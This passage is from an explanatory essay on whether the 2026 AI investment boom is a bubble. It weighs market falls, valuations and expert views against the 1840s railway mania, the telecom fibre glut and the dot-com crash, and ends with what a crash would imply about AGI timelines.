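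A fall that large can happen even if the earlier price was rational. If a share's dividends grow at a steady rate g for ever and investors want a return of r, its fundamental value is next year's dividend divided by r − g. If investors want a 10 per cent return, a share whose dividends will grow by 6 per cent a year is worth 25 times next year's dividend. If they cut their growth forecast to 3 per cent, it is worth only about 14 times that dividend, a fall of 43 per cent. The Korean fall could therefore mean that investors were irrational in June or that they received new information in July.

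In China, the STAR 50 index of technology companies fell 40 per cent between July and late October, and several newspapers declared that the country's AI bubble had burst. Weak demand contributed to the fall, but so did political limits on Chinese exports, which are not evidence that investors had overestimated AI.

The American market held up until November. The S&P 500 was 10 per cent below its record by 20 November, and the Nasdaq 100, which has a larger share of technology companies, was soon down almost 20 per cent. Investors worried about the growing cost of data centres. They also had to consider the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China, which led to a Senate hearing with Jensen Huang on 3 December.

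The scandal makes the fall harder to interpret, but it can't easily explain all of it. In July 2025 Nvidia made up 7.3 per cent of the S&P 500, so even a 30 per cent fall in its shares would directly take only about 2.2 per cent off the index. The rest of the fall must have come from other companies, though the scandal may have frightened investors away from some of those too.

The company results in late October are cleaner evidence. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent, their largest one-day fall ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors disliked the slow growth of its search business, which some fear AI is replacing. The company had also spent more cash than it brought in. Microsoft beat expectations, and its shares rose about 4 per cent. Investors were apparently checking each company's accounts rather than buying anything connected with AI.

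On 4 December, the day after Huang's hearing, reports came out that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Nvidia's shares fell another 8 per cent that day, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 per cent. The scandal does not explain well why CoreWeave fell further than Nvidia, so the news about OpenAI probably mattered.

Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price within days of listing, but by 4 December they stood 45 per cent above it. That raised the company's value from about $1.5 trillion at the offer price to almost $2.2 trillion. Before the sale, PitchBook (2026) calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so it would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60 per cent a year to reach that range. PitchBook also estimated that the shares would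 be worth 70 to 81 per cent less if Anthropic kept less than 35 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its service. Buyers in December paid more than twice the valuation PitchBook analysed, so they need even faster growth, better margins or a longer boom.

### Do the experts think it is a bubble?

Central banks have mostly warned about what would happen if AI shares fell, without claiming to know that they will. The Bank of England said in October 2025 that AI companies might be overvalued and the risk of a sharp correction was growing, and the head of the International Monetary Fund agreed. In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, warned that a sharp fall in asset prices could cause large losses in private credit. By October nearly all officials at the US Federal Reserve's meeting were concerned about AI debt and "complex and opaque financing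 structures". These warnings suggest that officials think a crash would be costly, but not necessarily that they think one is probable, because a supervisor's job is to worry about unlikely disasters.

The most confident verdict comes from Marco Grotteria and Phillip Othen, researchers at London Business School and Cambridge, who put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at about 97 per cent. They trained language models on articles from The Economist going back to 1843, and used the models to judge whether about 486,000 articles on markets described a bubble. London Business School publicised the study on 25 November and told readers in the headline to expect a major market collapse.

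The study's own record doesn't support that headline. On average, the method implied a 20 per cent chance of a major crash within six months of a reported bubble, about three and a half times the historical frequency of 5.7 per cent. At the historical rate, an investor who sold after every such report would usually have sold too early. The 97 per cent also measures how much today's articles sound like earlier articles about bubbles. If journalists worry about a bubble because everybody else does, the method will pick up their worry, whether or not AI companies can earn the money.

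The banks that deny there is a bubble cite companies' profits and revenue. Peter Oppenheimer, chief equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, argued that the largest companies' share prices had risen because their profits had, and that the prices were much lower relative to expected earnings than in the dot-com era. JPMorgan applied a five-part test in December 2025 and concluded that AI did not meet the usual criteria for a bubble, because real revenue supported the investment. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, also said AI companies had real revenue, unlike many dot-com companies.

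These are good arguments against the idea that investors are buying only promises, but they are weaker when applied to the data centres, because reported profits depend on how long companies assume the chips will last. A company that buys $475 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over six years records an expense of $79 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the annual expense should be $158 billion. Profits would then look $79 billion a year too high, and shares would look cheaper than they are. Some of the chip makers' profits also come from sales to customers they helped to fund. The four hyperscalers' free cash flow reassured analysts in 2025, but it has fallen by 70 per cent in a year.

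Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan also earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds, so they, like AI executives, have a commercial interest in the boom. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was more cautious than his bank's analysts. He said in October 2025 that AI was real and would pay off overall, but that some of the money invested would be wasted. Cars and televisions had paid off too, he said, though most people involved in them had not done well.

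Sam Altman said in August 2025 that he believed there was an AI bubble. OpenAI needed to raise enormous sums, so the statement went against his own interest, which makes it more informative than an executive's announcement that AGI is near. It may have done him little harm. Investors still valued OpenAI at $500 billion that October, more than three times its value a year earlier, and a warning about overpriced AI companies could hurt small rivals more than the market leader. The warning also doesn't contradict his forecasts of AGI. Still, if he talked about AI only to push up its price, he would have had no reason to say it.

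## What do railways, telecoms and the dot-com boom show?

Investors can lose most of their money on a technology that works. This happened with British railways in the 1840s, and again around 2000 with American telecoms networks and internet shares. These booms are probably a better guide to how an AI bubble might end than the AI winters, because today's AI already does much more than AI did in the 1970s or 1980s.

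### British railways in the 1840s

Parliament had to approve every new railway in Britain, so its records show how fast the mania grew. It approved 91 miles of line in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the government's budget was about £50 million. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who has studied both the railway and the telecoms booms. The investors he mentions include Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

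Promoters typically said that a mile of railway would cost £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year. Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012) shows that the new lines cost 50 to 100 per cent more than promised and mostly brought in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Yearly revenue might therefore be 3.6 per cent of the construction cost (£1,250 on £35,000) instead of the 10 per cent investors expected, and the railway still had to pay for coal and staff out of it.

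People wanted to travel by train, and the railways' total revenue rose by more than half between 1845 and 1850, from about £8.8 million to £13.8 million. But the network grew by 161 per cent, so revenue per mile fell from £3,470 to £2,080. The best-known index of railway shares fell 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, originally priced at £50, had once stood at £120 and were down to £20.

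The public blamed George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks the fraud hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them, since well-run railways also lost money on their new lines. Some critics also exaggerated. Arthur Smith claimed in an 1848 pamphlet that the railways made no profits at all, but the main lines kept paying dividends, though smaller ones. If AI shares crash, people may likewise look for a dishonest executive to blame when the main cause is that too many companies built too much.

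Investors in 1845 had some reason for optimism. Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, was about half the size, and share prices collapsed then too, but its lines made money once they opened. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it a wildly speculative episode that was profitable for investors. Someone who sold in 1837 because the boom looked mad would have missed those profits, but buying in 1845 because the earlier railways had succeeded would have led to heavy losses. Odlyzko argues that reliable figures available in the 1840s showed there would be too little demand for the new lines, and that investors ignored those figures for years.

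### "Doubling every 100 days"

In the late 1990s, many of the American companies laying optical fibre across the country believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from WorldCom, a telephone company whose subsidiary UUNet ran one of the largest internet networks. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) cites an industry report that traced it to a WorldCom press release. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, says the first formal mention was in a paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell.

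| When | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| February 1997 | WorldCom, in a press release | Traffic doubles about every three months |
| 1997 | O'Dell, quoted by Inktomi | Traffic doubles every 100 days |
| April 1998 | US Commerce Department | The same, citing Inktomi |
| September 2000 | Kevin Boyne, UUNet's chief operating officer | Usage has doubled every three months for five years |
| Late 2000 | James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3 | Traffic doubles every three or four months, so fibre will stay scarce |

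TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) found that one footnote for the figure in the Commerce Department's report cited only a phone interview with someone at J.D. Power, a market-research company.

The claim had once been true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996, when the web brought the general public online, doubling roughly every 110 days. From 1997 it doubled about once a year. Over four years, traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold.

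Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic had not kept doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* starts from the 15 terabytes a month that the American internet backbone carried at the end of 1994, when a government agency still funded it and measured its traffic. If that had doubled every three months for six years, it would have reached 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of the world's 500 million users. Most users had modems that could send 28,000 bits per second at best, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

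WorldCom officials later defended the number by telling Dreazen that they had meant the capacity of UUNet's network, not the traffic on it. If a company opens a second line from New York to Los Angeles as a spare, its capacity on that route doubles even if traffic stays the same. The record that Odlyzko (2010) collected in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, fits this explanation. In May 2000 O'Dell said that UUNet's capacity doubled every four months, and at the end of the year he wrote that traffic doubled every year while capacity grew eightfold. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked for WorldCom, called the claim "an honest characterization" of demand from UUNet's customers. But Boyne's statement was about usage, and investors who heard it had no reason to think he meant capacity.

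Many engineers knew the claim was false but did not say so in public. Young (2010), in a reply on the same mailing list, quotes Odlyzko's summary of what its members told him. Newcomers and people at small companies had mostly taken the claim seriously, but experienced engineers at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that it was false. Some kept quiet because they felt it would be disloyal to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. At one carrier, Genuity, managers feared that if they gave the true figure, people would suspect the company of losing market share.

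Odlyzko saw these incentives while working at AT&T. The company's internet unit had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At the end of 2000 he persuaded the unit's managers that it was only doubling, and many of them seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling annually. But the story that it was falling behind had helped the unit get money from the rest of the company. Writing about a related myth, that data networks were usually congested, Odlyzko said that "few people were lying" but many had incentives to keep it going.

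### The fibre that nobody used

American telecoms companies laid $90 billion worth of fibre-optic cable between 1997 and 2001, according to the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. In April 2001, traffic used less than 3 per cent of the long-distance network. Odlyzko calculates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the length of fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and that better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

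Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of the network. The table sets total demand at the end of 1997 to 1 and applies Odlyzko's growth rates for four years.

| Use | Demand in 1997 | Growth per year | Demand in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 0.10 | 100% | 1.60 |
| Companies' private lines and data networks | 0.45 | 40% | 1.73 |
| Telephone calls | 0.45 | 10% | 0.66 |
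| Total | 1.00 | | 3.99 |

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, as WorldCom claimed, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, far more than even the new capacity could have handled. It was therefore reasonable for companies that believed the claim to build.

The 3 per cent figure somewhat overstates the glut. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* reports that the figure left out the capacity that networks reserve for breakdowns, about 40 per cent of the total on an average network. Digging a trench also costs much more than the fibre inside it, so it makes sense to lay extra strands. But bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 per cent in each of two successive years, so a connection that had cost $1,000 went for about $120. Most of the long-distance data carriers went bankrupt. Odlyzko put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and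 $50 billion elsewhere.

Equipment makers also lost money because they had financed their own customers, much as Nvidia does today. Lucent, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, had $7.2 billion in customer-financing commitments by March 2000, roughly 19 per cent of its 1999 sales, according to CFO magazine. It lent about $700 million to Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001 and sued Lucent for $10 billion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Winstar Files for Bankruptcy, Blames Lucent* (2001). Nortel gave NETtel $150 million in credit. After NETtel failed, the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Lazonick and March record in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* that Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its staff from 153,000 to 29,800.

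### How much did the claim matter?

Scott Cleland, a telecoms analyst, told PBS that WorldCom's figure was "the single number behind the Internet bubble". That probably overstates its role, because the Telecommunications Act of 1996 had also opened the industry to new competitors, borrowing was cheap, and the new optical equipment was impressive in its own right. Kevin Werbach, a former Federal Communications Commission official, told Dreazen, "Nobody forced these companies to build so many redundant networks."

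The history of Global Crossing suggests that the exaggerated claim about internet traffic did matter. The company laid cables under the Atlantic, and its business plan assumed, correctly, that traffic would double every year. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, says that competitors inspired by the myth of much faster growth then laid cables too. Global Crossing had also expanded on land and manipulated its accounts, so the competitors were not its only problem. It went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. An AI company with a realistic forecast could fail in the same way if exaggerated claims led its rivals to build so many data centres that prices fell.

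Talk of AGI has a lot in common with WorldCom's claim. Both began with real and very fast progress, and both used an ambiguous term. "Traffic" could mean capacity, and "AGI" can mean anything from a versatile chatbot to a machine that replaces most workers. WorldCom's claim also spread through people who gained from it. *Who's to blame for the telecom meltdown?* (Lashinsky, 2002) quotes Odlyzko's complaint about "incessant repetition by people who found it convenient".

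But WorldCom's claim was about the present and was already false, whereas nobody can yet check whether AGI will arrive in 2029. Outsiders also now measure AI progress. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, the nearest equivalent to the traffic figure, and it has grown faster than at least one careful forecaster expected. Computing power was also scarce in late 2026, whereas most fibre lay idle in 2001. But labs use much of that computing power for future models, so, like UUNet's capacity, it reflects the customer demand they expect rather than current demand.

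### The dot-com shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index nearly doubled in 1999 and closed above 5,000 in March 2000. On the day it first passed 5,000, George Gilder, an author whose recommendations had drawn investors into fibre companies, gave the opening talk at an optical-fibre conference. In *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*, Hecht thinks Gilder was right that fibre would be a disruptive technology but failed to see that this could produce a destructive bubble. The value of JDS Uniphase, which made optical parts, peaked at $181 billion and later fell to a few billion.

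By October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen 78 per cent, to about 1,100. It did not return to 5,000 until 2015. American consumer prices had risen by almost 40 per cent since the peak, so someone who bought then and sold in 2015 lost over a quarter of their investment after inflation, not counting dividends.

Even the most successful survivors' share prices took years to recover. Amazon's shares fell about 94 per cent from their 1999 peak, to roughly $6, and did not return to that peak until 2009. Cisco, which made equipment for the internet and stayed profitable through most of the period, did not pass its March 2000 closing high until December 2025. If an investor had put $1,000 into each of ten internet companies at the peak, and nine had failed while the tenth was Amazon, she would have got her $10,000 back in late 2017.

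Some of the failed companies had good ideas too early. Investors in Pets.com were right that people would buy pet food online, but they didn't profit from it. The company closed in November 2000, nine months after selling shares to the public, and became a standing joke. Another company, Chewy, now sells more than $11 billion worth of pet supplies a year, mostly online.

### Is the AI boom bigger?

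The Wall Street Journal estimated in September 2026 that AI investment amounted to 3.6 per cent of American output, compared with 2.2 per cent for the railroad projects of the 1800s and 1.1 per cent for the internet build-out of 1996 to 2003.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of years and country. The internet figure covers two or three years after the crash, when companies had cut back, so if it is an average, the figure for the peak year would be higher. The railway figure is for the United States. Odlyzko estimates that British railway investment in 1847 was equivalent to more than $1 trillion in the American economy of about 2009, which is about 7 per cent of output. The AI boom is half as large as a share of output. That share also does not measure demand, since a country could spend 7 per cent of its output on something people badly need.

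The ratios also don't account for how long the assets last. If railway track and embankments last 40 years, a year's investment of 2.2 per cent of output loses about 0.06 per cent of output in value each year. If 65 per cent of AI investment goes into chips that last six years and the rest into buildings that last 20, a year's investment of 3.6 per cent of output loses about 0.45 per cent of output each year. The AI spending is 1.6 times as large as the railway spending, but it has to earn about eight times as much each year to cover depreciation, or about 15 times as much if the chips last only three years.

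One advantage of chips' short lifespan is that a glut would mostly disappear within a few years if companies stopped buying new ones, whereas a glut of fibre can hold prices down for a decade.

### What makes a technology prone to bubbles?

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland compared 58 inventions to find out why only some led to bubbles. They identified four conditions that make a bubble more likely, and AI meets some of them better than others.

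- **Uncertainty.** Investors can't tell how well the technology will work or who will profit from it. AI clearly meets this condition. Even people who are sure that AGI is coming disagree about whether the labs, the chip makers or the customers will keep the money.
- **Single-purpose companies.** Investors can buy shares in companies whose fate depends on the technology. Until recently AI met this condition only partly, because most of the spending came from companies like Microsoft and Amazon, which have other large businesses. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 gave the public a much purer bet.
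- **Novice investors.** People with little experience join in, as many did with railways. This is the most doubtful of the four, since the boards of a few very rich companies decide most of the spending on data centres. But small investors can now buy Anthropic's shares, and some may take its $30 trillion market estimate literally.
- **A strong story.** A simple account of the future makes people confident and leads them to act together. It is hard to think of a stronger one than AGI.

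By this test, AI is prone to a bubble. But the conditions concern a technology and its investors rather than share prices, so AI would meet most of them even if its shares were cheap.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You's study of industry share prices suggests that roughly half of large booms end in a crash. It found 40 cases since 1926 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years and also beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices then fell by 40 per cent or more within the next two years. The chance of a crash was higher after larger rises, reaching about 80 per cent when an industry had beaten the market by 150 points. South Korea's 44 per cent fall in 2026 was large enough to count as a crash by this standard, but the American falls that autumn were not.

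Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), show how share prices could rise and crash even if investors were rational throughout. Uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable. With the 10 per cent return and 6 per cent growth of the earlier example, a share is worth 25 times next year's dividend. If growth is equally likely to be 3 or 9 per cent, the average is still 6, but the share is worth about 14 times the dividend in one case and 100 times in the other, so rational investors would pay the average of about 57 times. If they then learn that the true rate is 3 per cent, the price falls by three-quarters.

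Pástor and Veronesi mainly argue that share prices can fall even as a new technology succeeds, because the risk to investors grows. While the technology is small, its failure would hardly affect most people, so investors accept a fairly low return, say 8 per cent. Once the whole economy depends on it, its failure would also hurt their jobs and other savings, so they might want 11 per cent. The price of a share whose dividends grow by 5 per cent a year would then fall from 33 to 17 times next year's dividend. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with this in American railroads before 1861 and in internet shares. Economists have also found that dividends, growth and risk can explain British railway share prices in the 1840s, which contradicts Odlyzko's view that investors were deluded.

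AI may already have reached this stage, because technology companies make up so much of the American stock market. But the theory explains share prices better than it explains unused fibre. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre than customers wanted because many of them believed a false figure, and a higher discount rate does not account for that.

### Do bubbles pay for useful things?

Some writers think the benefits of bubbles outweigh the harm. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that each major technology since the industrial revolution has spread in two stages. In the first, speculators invest heavily and build the infrastructure, until a crash ruins many of them. In the second, usually after governments have brought in new rules, ordinary businesses put the infrastructure to use and most people benefit. Byrne Hobart and Tobias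 Huber go further in *Boom* (2024), arguing that a bubble gets people to simultaneously take risks that none of them would take alone. For example, a chip maker will expand if it expects new data centres, and a data-centre company will build if it expects new chips.

Britain did get its railways. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) put this argument to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of financial bubbles, and they were less sanguine about it. One problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without the mania. If Britain would have built the best lines five years later anyway, the mania's benefit was five extra years of using them, plus whatever the weaker lines were worth. Odlyzko also notes that the network could have been designed more efficiently. The benefit went largely to passengers and businesses, while families who had lost their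 savings paid for it.

Telecoms is the usual modern example of a boom that helped later businesses, because internet companies benefited from the cheap bandwidth. But Odlyzko has the impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market. Companies did reuse some of the empty ducts by pulling new fibre through them.

AI would probably leave less behind than the railways did. If a crash in 2027 left this year's data centres idle for five years, most of their $475 billion worth of chips would be nearly worthless by the end. The buildings and power connections, like the ducts, would still be useful. So would the published research and the models that anyone can download, which cost almost nothing to keep.

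### What would a crash show about AGI?

The earlier crashes give little reason to conclude that AGI was always a fantasy if the AI bubble bursts, though many people will. American internet traffic doubled in 2001 and grew another 85 per cent in 2002, while telecoms companies were going bankrupt. Investors had paid too much for networks, even though use of the internet was still growing.

In AI too, share prices have fallen while the technology advanced. South Korea's memory-chip makers led the country's stock market crash in June and July 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra weeks later. American technology shares were falling in November, the month AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

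A crash would still be some evidence against imminent AGI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI is near. She puts the chance of a crash within two years at 40 per cent if AGI is near, since a price war or a debt crisis could happen anyway, and at 60 per cent if it is not. After a crash, she should lower her estimate from 30 to about 22 per cent. If two years pass without one, she should raise it to about 39 per cent. She would learn more from the cause of a crash than from the crash itself. If shares fell because several labs had trained much larger models that were hardly better than the old ones, that would be a good reason to expect AGI later, but a fall caused by cheap models forcing down prices would not be.

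A boom is also weak evidence, for similar reasons. Share prices can rise because interest rates fall or investors copy one another. In 1845, soaring railway share prices were a poor guide even to the next five years of railway revenue.

A crash could also delay AGI without showing that it had been far away. After 2001, new fibre companies could hardly raise money, however good their plans were. Frontier labs need far more money than most earlier AI researchers did, so a crash might force them to postpone their largest training runs for years. Computing power from bankrupt data centres might be sold cheaply, which would help universities and small companies, but it probably wouldn't make up for the loss of hundreds of billions of dollars a year in new investment.
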